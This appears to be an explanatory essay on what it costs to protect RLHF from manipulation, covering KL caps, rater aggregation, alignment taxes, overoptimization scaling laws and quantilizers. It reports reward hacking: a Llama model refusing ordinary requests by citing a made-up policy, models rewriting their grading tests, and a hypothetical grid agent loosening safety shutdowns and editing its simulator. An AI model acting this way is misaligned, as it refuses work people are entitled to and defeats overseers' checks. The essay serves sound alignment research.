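# What it costs to protect human feedback from manipulation in AI training, and whether developers would keep paying

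## What hardening human feedback means, and the three kinds of cost

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers use it mainly on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, after the model has learned to predict text. Before RLHF, the model continues a prompt in whatever way its training text suggests, whether or not that is helpful. RLHF makes it more likely to give answers that people approve of.

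Training on human approval works because approval and quality usually go together. But people can approve of responses that aren't good, and a model trained hard enough on approval will tend to find responses like these. Hardening human feedback means changing how a developer collects or uses people's judgements so that the model gains less from such responses. These changes have costs, and whether companies keep the changes in place depends partly on how large those costs are.

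### From a rater's choice to a trained model

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes the pipeline in four steps. Human raters rank several answers that a model gives to the same prompt. If more than one rater judged the same answers, the developer combines their rankings, for instance by majority vote. A second model, the reward model, learns from the rankings to score any answer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the first model to produce higher-scoring answers.

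InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, shows the details. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, report hiring about 40 contractors as raters. For each prompt a rater ranked between four and nine answers, which yields between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons. The reward model learned to predict these. If it gives answer A the score r_A and answer B the score r_B, its predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

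1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two responses have equal scores, a rater has a predicted 50% chance of choosing either one, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the raters' choices.

After that, the reward model stands in for the raters. In the reinforcement learning stage InstructGPT answered prompts from a set of 31,000 with no human labels attached, the reward model scored each answer, and each update made high-scoring answers likelier. OpenAI added a brake. The reward for an answer was

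r − β × log(p_new / p_ref)

where p_new is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, and p_ref is the probability under the reference model, meaning the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. An answer that has become ten times likelier than it was costs 2.3β, and one whose probability hasn't moved costs nothing. Averaged over the model's own answers, that logarithm is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model has drifted. The whole deducted term is the KL penalty, and β sets how steep it is.

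### Two kinds of error

There are two places in this pipeline where a model can earn more reward without improving. Casper, Davies and colleagues treat them separately in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), and the difference matters for what follows.

The reward model can mispredict the raters' judgments. It is trained on their verdicts on a limited sample of outputs and has to extrapolate to the rest, while reinforcement learning pushes the language model toward the highest-scoring outputs, which are often far from that sample. Without a KL penalty, language models trained this way often produce the crudest result, which is gibberish that scores well although no rater ever approved of it.

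A recent experiment shows the pattern under controlled conditions, though with an AI judge (a language model that scores outputs in place of a rater). *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) planted known biases in the training score, such as favouring particular words or answers that praise themselves. With those two biases, on both datasets, the training score kept rising after a certain step while a clean score fell or levelled off. This did not happen in two of the eight settings, and the researchers guess that the behaviour was too rare for the model to discover. So a flaw in the judge does no damage until the model discovers it during training, and the time this takes varies a lot.

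The raters can also be wrong about the output. Casper and colleagues retell an example in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object. Raters saw only flat images, so they approved when the hand moved into their line of sight to the object, which looked the same as reaching for it. A perfect reward model would not have helped, because it would have correctly predicted their approval. InstructGPT had a milder version of the problem. When it was asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, its answer was that there was no way to predict this accurately, followed by a list of the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspected their own instructions, which had told raters to reward humility about what one knows. Raters may have rewarded hedging instead, and the reward model may have been trained to do the same.

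Rater error is harder to notice than a flaw in the reward model. A developer who suspects the reward model can check whether people agree with its scores on fresh outputs. If the people are the problem, this check repeats their mistake, and Casper and colleagues point out that failures in training and evaluation will then occur together. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists another class of exploits in which a model tampers with its surroundings, for example by rewriting the tests that grade its code. Hardening human feedback does not prevent these exploits because they don't involve a rater.

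### Three safeguards

**Capped optimization** is any limit on how hard a developer trains a model against the reward, such as the KL penalty in InstructGPT. The penalty works mainly on the reward model's errors, because it keeps the model near outputs that raters have seen and the reward model can score reliably. It also slows the model's gains from raters' errors, but it slows real improvement too, because it penalizes any drift from the original model. How much a developer gives up therefore depends on where overoptimization sets in, the point past which a higher score stops meaning better outputs. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) counts this kind of limit among the largely static defences, which don't detect exploitation as it emerges.

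A **restricted output format** limits the form of what raters see. In an early OpenAI project on summarization, which Coyne quotes, Stiennon and colleagues defined the task as writing summaries of fewer than 48 tokens (words or pieces of words). Whatever their reasons for the limit, a rater can check a summary of that size against its source more easily than a page of fluent prose, and it has less room for padding that merely impresses. This safeguard addresses raters' errors and also stops a reward model from overrating length. Developers give up whatever a longer or freer answer would have done better, including the accuracy a model can lose by having to keep its answers checkable (the legibility tax).

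**Aggregation** means combining several raters' judgements of the same item into one label. If each rater picks the worse answer 20% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of three is wrong about 10% of the time. Aggregation too addresses raters' errors, but only the ones they don't share. If a confident tone misleads all three raters into picking the worse answer, the majority label is wrong as well, and Casper and colleagues note that mistakes can correlate across raters. Coyne argues that majority labels suit matters of fact, where disagreement is mostly noise, but are poorly suited to cases where the developer wants to learn about the disagreement itself.

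OpenAI mostly did not aggregate raters' labels for InstructGPT. Its raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time, which left plenty of disagreement for aggregation to address, but a single rater labelled most comparisons "for cost reasons" (Ouyang et al.).

The three safeguards overlap, and none of them stops a falsehood that is short, convincing to most people and close to what the reference model would have written.

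### Leike's three taxes

AI researchers call the extra cost of making a model aligned the "alignment tax". Jan Leike, one of the two team leads on InstructGPT, divided it into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a post from no later than January 2023.

A performance tax means that the aligned model does worse at some task than the unaligned one. InstructGPT had one at first, because RLHF lowered its scores on several public benchmarks, including two sets of reading-comprehension questions and a test of translation from French. Mixing some ordinary text prediction back into the training reversed most of the decline. Ouyang and colleagues also tried a heavier KL penalty, but it reduced the reward significantly and never fully restored the two reading-comprehension scores.

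Development taxes are the effort and money that go into alignment. For hardening, the main expense is feedback, since three raters per comparison cost about three times as much as one. Leike's "pretty rough" guess was that InstructGPT's development cost 5–20% of GPT-3's. The final training run of the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days (a unit of computing work), under 2% of GPT-3's 3,640, so most of his estimate must be for people, code and experiments. Casper and colleagues expect companies to cut corners on feedback, for example by taking free data from their own users.

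The time-to-deployment tax is the delay between having a pretrained model and having a sufficiently aligned one. In practice, it depends on how quickly a team can collect judgements, train on them, find what went wrong and repeat the process. According to Leike, the pipeline took about nine months for GPT-3 and about three once the team could reuse data and code. He didn't expect it to stay that fast, because when models take on tasks that people struggle to evaluate, the old pipeline no longer works and a developer has to build a new one.

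These figures are for systems from 2022 and cover the total cost of RLHF. The cost of hardening is the difference between the cost of RLHF with the safeguards and without them, which nobody was measuring.

### Pricing lost capability as compute

Benchmark points are hard to compare with dollars, so Leike proposed measuring lost performance by how much extra computing power the aligned model needs when it answers to perform as well as the unaligned model. If it needs T% more, the performance tax is T%.

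His examples use best-of-n, which means drawing n outputs and keeping the one that scores highest. A model that always needs best-of-2 to catch up does two units of work where one used to be enough, so the tax is 100%. Now take a model that needs best-of-4 on a tenth of its tasks and a single draw on the rest. Its average work per task is

0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3

and the tax is 30%. The post says 40%, which is simply 4 × 10%. That figure counts all four draws on the hard tasks as extra, though the unaligned model would have needed one of them as well. In general, n draws on a fraction f of tasks make a tax of f × (n − 1).

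The conversion is useful, but some lost abilities may not come back however many outputs the developer draws. The developer also needs a way to pick the best of the n outputs. Using the reward model for this selects for the reward model's errors again, so the developer regains capability by giving up some of the cap's protection.

### How much tax a market would bear

Leike wrote that in a competitive market even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive, because customers who buy access to a model through a programming interface can easily switch suppliers. By his own conversion, a 10% tax means drawing a second response from the model on one task in ten. His example was DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with more conservative restrictions than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less adoption. He conceded that this was only a correlation, as the products differed in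 other ways.

He made an exception for AI systems that do alignment research inside a company, where no customer is comparing prices. If that work cost 1% of a new model's development budget, a tax of 1,000% would raise it to 11%, which a developer might well accept.

*Against ubiquitous alignment taxes* (2023) disputes the premise about the market, arguing that small taxes are fatal only where competition is efficient. The post expected a few cautious technology giants to settle into a comfortable oligopoly with room for some waste, but it made this forecast when the race between Google and the partnership of Microsoft and OpenAI had barely begun. It added that governments can impose the same tax on everyone, which is consistent with Leike's claim because he was describing a market with no enforced common standard.

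A more radical reply is that the tax can be negative. The main example in *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a 2024 post, is RLHF, which researchers developed for alignment and every leading company then adopted because it made models more useful. *Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk* calls such methods windfalls and defines them by their effect on a company's profits over the next 3 to 12 months. The evidence for RLHF is good. Raters preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Raters who had produced none of the training data liked the InstructGPT models about as much, and the models made up facts about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks where the answer had to come from a given text.

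One reader of the 2024 post objected that RLHF combines training for helpfulness with training for harmlessness, and that a company would probably get an even more capable model if it told its raters to reward helpfulness and ignore harmlessness. Another pointed out that alignment work could make AI more useful on average while a safe system remained harder to build than a dangerous one. The authors replied that some methods inherently improve both usefulness and safety, and that RLHF is the best example.

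The argument uses the wrong baseline for hardening. The fact that RLHF beats no RLHF is little help in judging whether a second and third rater per comparison would pay for themselves, and OpenAI decided against the expense for most of its comparisons. Still, a safeguard could have a negative tax of its own. Customers notice gibberish and tiresome hedging, so a company that trains them away has a better product to sell. Errors that fool raters will often fool customers too, at least for a while, and until customers notice them, removing them won't increase sales. Which sort of error dominates in a commercial model is an empirical question, and the answer could well change as models grow more capable.

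Ease of implementation matters as well as price. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique when it is simple to implement and does little harm to general capabilities. The KL penalty is simple to implement because it only adds one term to a formula, but hiring, instructing and paying several times as many raters is not.

No published study appears to measure the cost of all three safeguards together on a frontier model. One of the nearest is *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), which measures how much less useful a model's replies to harmless questions become after safety training. It compares the model with the same model without that training, so that a weakness it already had in some language isn't attributed to the training. The same design would suit hardening, with one model trained with a safeguard and one without. For now, the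 estimates have to come from separate cases that differ in model, year and definition of quality. Adding them up would also be risky, because a tight cap may leave less for extra raters to catch, and a short format may make each rater cheaper.

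## Limiting optimization against a learned reward model

How much developers give up by capping optimization depends on when overoptimization begins. Nobody had measured that point carefully until 2022, because tracking quality throughout optimization takes a huge number of human judgements.

### The experiment of October 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used InstructGPT's training set-up but avoided the expense of human raters by replacing them with a 6-billion-parameter reward model. OpenAI had trained this model on real raters' choices, and the experiment treated its score, the gold reward, as an answer's true quality. The model picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these choices. They then optimized a language model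 against the smaller reward models to see how the gold reward changed.

The gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the small reward model's score kept climbing. This happened both under best-of-n optimization, with n as high as 60,000, and under reinforcement learning.

One test question was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. When a 12-million-parameter reward model picked the best of 10 answers, it chose "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100 answers, it chose a sentence about a tornado stirring up debris, which it scored almost four times as high as "A sponge" but which had a gold score of −0.34. Results for single questions are erratic, and out of 30,000 answers the model chose one about potholes that had a slightly higher gold score than "A sponge". The smooth rise and fall in gold score appears only when scores are averaged over many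 questions.

### The fitted curves

Gao and colleagues measured how far optimization had moved the model by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model. The gain in gold reward then followed one formula for best-of-n,

R = d(α − βd)

and another for reinforcement learning,

R = d(α − β log d)

α and β are numbers fitted to the data, and this β is unrelated to the weight of InstructGPT's KL penalty. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold reward improves at the start, and β sets how fast the reward model's errors reduce that improvement.

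The best-of-n formula is better supported than the reinforcement learning formula. The researchers chose it using data only up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they extended the data to 60,000. They chose the reinforcement learning formula because it fitted better than the alternatives they tried, and they note that it probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. However, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula also fitted results from methods that train a model directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. With GPT-4's preferences as the gold reward, the formula's error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Correcting for answer length did not stop the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

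Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to the reward model extrapolating badly. If longer answers were better throughout its training data, for example, it may go on rewarding length long after length has stopped helping. A cap on optimization is worth having because of errors like this. They reach this explanation because random noise alone would not make the gold reward fall. Suppose the reward model's score were true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Picking high scores would then select partly for luck, so the gain would be smaller than it looked, but more optimization would never make the answers worse. If the noise had a quarter of the variance of true quality, 80% of the apparent gain would be real.

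### What a cap costs

For best-of-n, the KL divergence depends only on the number of draws:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Using the natural logarithm, that comes to 0.64 for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 3.17 for n = 64. The values of d are 0.80, 1.35 and 1.78, so going from 4 draws to 64 only slightly more than doubles the distance.

The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at a distance of d = α/2β, where the gain is α²/4β. (A caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum score, but by the formula it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) A developer who stops at x times the peak's distance gets a share x(2 − x) of the maximum gain. The corresponding share on the reinforcement learning curve is x(1 − log x).

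| Distance, compared with the peak | Gain kept, best-of-n | Gain kept, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 44% | 60% |
| Half | 75% | 85% |
| At the peak | 100% | 100% |
| One and a half times | 75% | 89% |
| Twice | 0% | 61% |
| Three times | −300% | −30% |

A cap at the peak loses none of the gain. A developer loses some by misjudging where the peak is, but on these curves a rough estimate is good enough. For best-of-n, the share of the gain lost is the square of the relative error, so a cap that is 10% off loses 1% of the gain and a cap that is 30% off loses 9%. Training far past the peak is worse than stopping too early, because it leaves the model worse than the reference model, while a model stopped early is still an improvement.

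The cost of computing also limits how far a developer is likely to overshoot the best-of-n peak. If the peak is at 64 draws, about 5 draws cover half the distance to it and give three quarters of the gain for a thirteenth of the computing. Going one and a half times that distance would take about 3,400 draws per answer, and losing the whole gain would take nearly 900,000. Few developers would pay for that much computing.

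Nothing similar slows reinforcement learning. In the experiment, without a KL penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. A run twice as long as the best length therefore ends at about twice the best d, where it has lost 39% of the peak gain. A developer also can't find the peak with best-of-n and stop reinforcement learning at the same KL divergence, because reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence to reach the same result.

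### Finding the peak

As the reward model grows, β shrinks smoothly, so the developer can optimize further before the gold reward peaks and begins to fall. More comparisons also help, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, the reward models in the experiment did little better than chance. Training four times over on the same comparisons made no difference, while four times as many new comparisons helped considerably. To some extent, then, a developer can choose between paying raters for more labels and accepting a tighter cap on optimization.

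When the model being trained had 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion, it gained less from optimization, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This is some evidence that the same KL cap might work for bigger models, though only two sizes were compared, both tiny by current standards.

A real developer also has to pay people to provide the gold reward. Finding its peak means having them judge answers sampled at several points in training, which delays the run. Their judgments show only where their approval peaks. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that their curves leave out any difference between what raters choose and what people really want.

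Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found an extreme version of this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They copied the 2022 design, with an AI judge, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, as the gold reward model. They trained smaller AI judges to reproduce its scores, which ran from 0 to 9. Some of the small judges scored immediately, and others reasoned in writing first. The researchers then trained three language models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, against the small judges.

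With judges that did not reason, the gold reward again rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall and raised the peak, but every run ended in severe exploitation of the judge. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold reward kept rising, slowly at first and then quickly after about 700 to 1,000 training steps.

When the researchers read the outputs, they found that this apparent success came from a trick. A version of Llama 3.1 had learned to refuse the request, cite an invented policy that forbade it, and add a note praising the refusal. Asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, it claimed that the platform did not allow essays. It did this consistently across the 100 examples they checked. The gold judge still missed the trick after they rewrote its instructions to target it. GPT-4.1 missed it too, and on a creative-writing benchmark it preferred the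 Llama model's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

A developer watching the gold reward would have seen no peak and no reason to stop. The sudden jump was a clue, but real progress can also come in jumps. People exposed the problem by reading the answers, which takes little effort when the trick is this crude but would be much harder with a subtle one.

Testing the judge in advance would not have helped much either. Liu and colleagues trained two 4-billion-parameter reasoning judges, one with the gold judge's written reasoning and one without it. The two agreed with the gold judge almost equally often, scoring 85.9 and 85.1 respectively on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. Yet models trained against the judge that had learned from the written reasoning got high gold scores, while models trained against the other showed the usual collapse. This is a counterexample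 to earlier, weak evidence from Gao and colleagues that reward models with equal accuracy on held-out comparisons hold up equally well under optimization. A developer therefore can't set the cap from a single accuracy test and has to keep checking during the run.

### What the KL penalty adds

In the 2022 experiment, the KL penalty made the model settle earlier, which stopping the run would also have done. It did not steer optimization towards real improvements and away from the reward model's mistakes. Gao and colleagues varied the penalty and found that the gold reward depended only on how far the model had moved. At a given distance, a model trained with the penalty had a higher score from the reward model but no measurable advantage in gold reward. They warn that the result may be sensitive to their training settings.

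If it holds generally, the penalty is a convenience. The developer no longer has to choose when to stop, but has to choose the penalty's weight instead, which takes the same knowledge of where the peak is.

Liu and colleagues found that a KL penalty can be too weak to stop a model from exploiting its judge. They trained Llama 3.1 against their largest non-reasoning judge, which had 14 billion parameters, using KL weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and also with no penalty. The model came to exploit the judge in much the same way in every run. They left the penalty out of their other runs because it had brought no benefit, and they also left it out when training the judges themselves on a verifiable reward. The test doesn't prove that KL penalties are useless, since a heavy enough one would hold any model near its starting point. But none of the weights they tried worked, even though the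 largest was a hundred times the smallest, so a developer can't assume that some standard value will be safe.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why a weak KL penalty does so little. It starts from the known result that, if the penalty has weight λ, ideal training produces a model that multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by e^(r/λ), where r is the answer's reward, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Suppose the reward model overrates one answer by 2 points. Relative to correctly scored answers, the error multiplies that answer's probability by about 7 when λ = 1, 55 when λ = 0.5, and almost 3,000 when λ = 0.25, because halving the weight squares the factor.

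Developers can use the same work, from researchers at Apple, to forecast how much reward they would give up by setting a cap. The expected gain in reward from ideal training is exactly λ times the sum of the KL divergences in the two directions, from the new model to the reference model and back. A developer can estimate this gain before any training by scoring about a thousand of the reference model's answers to each prompt. The formula also allows for a second reward used only for measurement, so in principle a developer could score the same answers with a trusted judge and estimate where the judge's scores will peak. The estimates converge slowly when the penalty is weak, which is when overoptimization is worst.

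Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared real methods with this limit on summarization and on refusing harmful requests, using models of 1 and 7 billion parameters. Best-of-n came close to the limit at every distance, while two standard reinforcement learning algorithms fell well short. Some of the reward that seems to be lost because of a cap may therefore be lost because of the training algorithm, and better algorithms could reduce that loss. I would be more confident of this if the comparison had used a gold reward instead of the reward model's own score, because the 2022 experiment showed that a higher score at the same distance need not mean better answers.

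### Caps that limit rare outputs

Another weakness of KL divergence is that it is an average. Suppose the reference model gives a particular answer once in a million times, and training raises this to one time in ten. The answer has become 100,000 times more likely, yet the KL divergence is only about 1.06, well below the 1.84 for best-of-16. If the reward model overrates this answer, a KL cap that allows best-of-16 will not stop training from making it this common.

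The quantilizer, a 2015 design named by Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), limits how strongly a system optimizes for reward. It starts from a distribution of actions that people trust, such as the reference model's answers, ranks them by reward, and picks at random from the top fraction q, without favouring the very best. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) presents it as an alternative to software that maximizes a goal that leaves out things people care about.

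Taylor's guarantee is that a quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the reference model's, however wrong the reward is. It holds because no answer becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. If q is 10%, answers in the top tenth become 10 times as likely, and the rest are never chosen. If the reference model does an average of $1 of damage per thousand answers, the quantilizer does at most $10, even if every harmful answer is in the top tenth.

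Best-of-n has a similar guarantee, since its output is always one of n ordinary draws. The expected harm of the chosen answer can't exceed the expected harm of all n together, so it is at most n times that of a single draw. A developer who uses best-of-16 already has the protection of a quantilizer with q = 1/16. A model trained by reinforcement learning with only a KL penalty has no comparable guarantee.

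*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) calculates how much reward an agent could lose when it limits its optimization. In a simple case, the agent can stay in any state, but a few states report false rewards, so it picks at random among the states with high reported rewards. If at most 0.1% of the states are corrupt, it loses at most about 6% of the best possible reward. If 1% are corrupt, the maximum loss rises to 19%.

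The main objection is that the guarantee depends on a good trusted distribution and a good choice of q. *Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where a trusted distribution would come from and how anyone would choose an acceptable level of risk. As a developer adjusts q to optimize harder, performance can seem to improve while the risk grows until the system fails, possibly all at once. The temptation to do this would be strongest in a company whose competitors are doing the same. Quantilizing also isn't always the best choice. In *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, Ryan Carey (2019) found that it has the best guaranteed performance when the examples it draws on are good enough and the reward overestimates performance. If the reward underestimates performance, either plain imitation or full optimization has a better guarantee.

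Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that a KL penalty is too weak to prevent overoptimization when a developer has a fixed set of comparisons. They replace KL divergence with chi-squared divergence. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between each answer's new and old probabilities, whereas chi-squared divergence is based on the average of the ratio itself. That average is about 10,000 for the one-in-a-million answer above and about 8 for best-of-16. A chi-squared penalty is therefore much larger for the dangerous model than for the harmless one, which is the reverse of the KL ranking.

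This takes a one-line change to direct preference optimization, a common way of training on comparisons without a separate reward model, so it should cost almost nothing to develop. Huang and colleagues prove that the amount of data it needs depends on how well the comparisons cover the good answers a developer is aiming for. With ordinary methods, the comparisons have to cover every answer the model might drift towards. The proof assumes, as InstructGPT's reward model did, that raters choose between answers according to a fixed underlying score for each. Huang and colleagues also show that no algorithm can offer the same guarantee for more general preferences.

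The chi-squared penalty discourages rare good answers as strongly as rare bad ones. An excellent proof or an original piece of code may be something that the reference model would almost never write. A developer would hardly notice this loss in a chatbot that answers everyday questions, but it could remove most of the value of a model that is supposed to exceed what people have shown it. Collecting fresh labels during training is one way to let the model move further from the reference model safely, but it brings back the cost of raters.

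### Averaging several reward models

A developer can also make the reward model harder to fool, which moves the peak further out, so a cap sacrifices less. One method is to train several reward models and average their scores. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that, if the reward models are right on average, the reward lost by training on their mean instead of the gold reward shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is now the number of reward models. Four models should halve the loss, and halving it again should take sixteen. The developer has to train every model and run each one on every answer, so the computing cost of scoring grows in proportion to n, while each added model reduces the loss by less.

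The condition that reward models be right on average is plausible for errors caused by randomness in training, which differ from one model to the next. But it fails for errors that raters share, because every model learns them from the same labels. Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not cover systematic bias.

### When the model is much more capable

All the experiments so far used small models, and the worst result was a useless chatbot. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that for a sufficiently capable system, optimizing past the peak could end in catastrophe. The argument applies to goals that reward outcomes regardless of how the system achieves them. In one example, a coding agent manages the software of a power grid and earns reward for fewer outages and for passing simulated safety tests. The agent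 is competent enough to raise its reward by loosening the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, which reduces outages, and by editing the simulator so that the tests still pass.

Researchers have proved that, under certain conditions, a goal that is safe to optimize without limit would have to contain an impractical amount of information about what people want. They also proved a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information the goal contains, some goal and some limit on optimization together do better than doing nothing. As in the 2022 results, optimization first helps and then hurts, but here the harm is much greater.

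The first proof assumes that the value of one outcome gives the system no information about the value of any other, or at least of any outside the same cluster. Real reward models generalize more than that, though imperfectly. The second proof shows that a good limit exists but gives no way to find it. Marklund and colleagues also accept that limiting capability reduces the value a system can produce.

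The cost of capping optimization depends most on whether the cap must tighten as models improve. Gao and colleagues found no sign that it must in models between 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, but they cautioned that their curves may not hold once models can manipulate the reward model on purpose. Marklund and colleagues argue that the safe amount of optimization depends on how fully the goal captures what people want. On this view, if that fit does not improve as models become more capable, developers will have to leave a growing share of their models' ability unused.

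## Dropping the KL penalty in reasoning training

In 2025, several research teams dropped the KL penalty when training reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. They had also replaced the reward model with an automatic check of the answer, known as a verifiable reward. The teams removed the KL cap on purpose, and other researchers have since measured some of the gains and losses.

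### Replacing raters with an automatic check

A program can compare a model's final answer to a maths problem with the known one, or run the model's code against a set of tests. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* that human feedback is expensive and can be biased, but that automatic checks need known solutions or thorough tests, which limits them to carefully prepared subjects. Essays and advice, for example, have no answer key that a program could check them against.

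*DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe from ByteDance and researchers at Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, shows how the training works. The model writes 16 answers to each maths problem. An answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches the known answer and −1 if it doesn't. To score each answer, the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from the answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the average is −0.5, each right answer scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the model more likely to produce the words in answers with positive scores and less likely to produce those in answers with negative scores. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing, so the recipe discards that problem and draws another.

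The check replaces raters but takes work to prepare. DAPO collected about 17,000 problems and used a language model to rewrite questions so that every answer was a whole number, which a program can read reliably. For example, if the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, the answer to the new question was a + b + c. A developer does this preparation once and can then score any number of answers.

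### Why the DAPO team dropped the penalty

In RLHF, the goal is to change a model's behaviour without moving it too far from where it started. The DAPO paper considers the KL penalty unnecessary for reasoning models because they can move a long way from their starting point during training. The paper also uses a rule-based reward because models often learn to exploit reward models.

Drifting far from the reference model is dangerous when a reward model has to extrapolate. But comparing an answer with a known one is just as accurate when the reasoning is unfamiliar, so if the check is sound, distance alone is not a reason to stop training.

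It is less clear that a model *has* to move far. Raising its success rate on a problem from 1% to 50% requires a KL divergence of at least 1.6, less than the 1.84 the formula gives for best-of-16. But Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning typically moves the model much further than it needs to, and the penalty applies to all of that movement.

DAPO's main result is a score of 50% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for school students. The team started from Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters that scored close to zero before training. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had reached 47% from the same model with twice as many training steps.

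This result doesn't show whether dropping the KL penalty raised the score, or by how much, because that was not one of the five changes the team tested in sequence. Their first attempt, with a standard algorithm, scored 30%. As they added the five changes one at a time, the score rose to 36%, 38%, 41%, 42% and 50%.

They also kept another limit, called clipping, which removes the incentive to raise a word's probability by more than a set proportion in one round of training. DAPO loosened this limit from 20% to 28%. Nothing in the recipe limits the total change over many rounds, so at 28% a round, a word could go from a probability of 1% to near certainty in about 19 rounds.

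### Training with and without the penalty

Three other papers make the comparison that DAPO lacks, training models with and without the KL penalty. *CARE-RFT* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) and *Self-Aligned Reward* (Han, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) used text models, and *APO* (Hong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) used a model that also takes images. All three used verifiable rewards. The last column of the table below gives the share of the improvement that the penalty prevented.

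| Experiment | Test | Before training | With penalty | Without penalty | Gain lost to penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B | MATH | 41.0% | 51.0% | 61.0% | 50% |
| Li and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | MATH | 49.8% | 60.2% | 72.4% | 54% |
| Hong and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | MathVista | 57.8% | 60.5% | 64.1% | 57% |
| Hong and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | MathVerse | 35.0% | 37.5% | 38.9% | 36% |
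| Han and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B | Average of five maths tests | 41.5% | 53.4% | 54.0% | 5% |

In the first two rows, a problem counts as solved if any of four attempts is right.

The weight of the penalty probably explains much of why one penalty halved the gain and the other reduced it by only a twentieth. Li and colleagues used a weight of 0.04, and Han and colleagues used 0.001, a fortieth as much. But their models and training data also differed, and each group compared only one weight with zero, so nobody knows at what weight between the two the loss in performance becomes serious.

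The results from Hong and colleagues are also less clear-cut than they look in the table. Almost all of the gap on MathVista came from questions about statistics, where the model scored 78.1% without the penalty and 69.4% with it. In the three other categories they list, the difference was less than a percentage point. The model without the penalty learned faster and stayed ahead for most of the run, but it later began to decline while the model with the penalty was still improving. A developer planning a longer run might have kept the penalty.

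Han and colleagues found that dropping the KL penalty did not consistently raise or lower scores. When they added a second reward that favoured concise, relevant answers, dropping the penalty lowered the average from 54.1% to 53.3%. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

In one case the penalty was essential. Liao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training*, trained models to answer questions about rooms shown in videos, such as how many chairs there are or how far apart two objects are. Training easily collapsed without a penalty. A weight of just 0.0001 prevented this, and their 2-billion-parameter model improved from 23.3% to 35.4%. At that weight, an answer that has become ten times more likely loses about 0.0002 of reward, while a correct choice earns 1. That is far too little to hold a model near its starting point, so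 the penalty presumably worked by steadying the updates. Liao and colleagues suspect that the collapse may be related to the nature of spatial problems.

### What the model loses elsewhere

The penalty can also preserve a model's performance on tasks other than maths. Li and colleagues trained their models only on maths, then gave them other tests, including TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The 3-billion-parameter model answered 48.9% of these questions correctly before training. After training, it answered 48.0% correctly with the penalty and 35.0% without it. Its score on a test of recognizing unanswerable questions fell from 37.2% to 35.1% with the penalty and to 24.9% without it.

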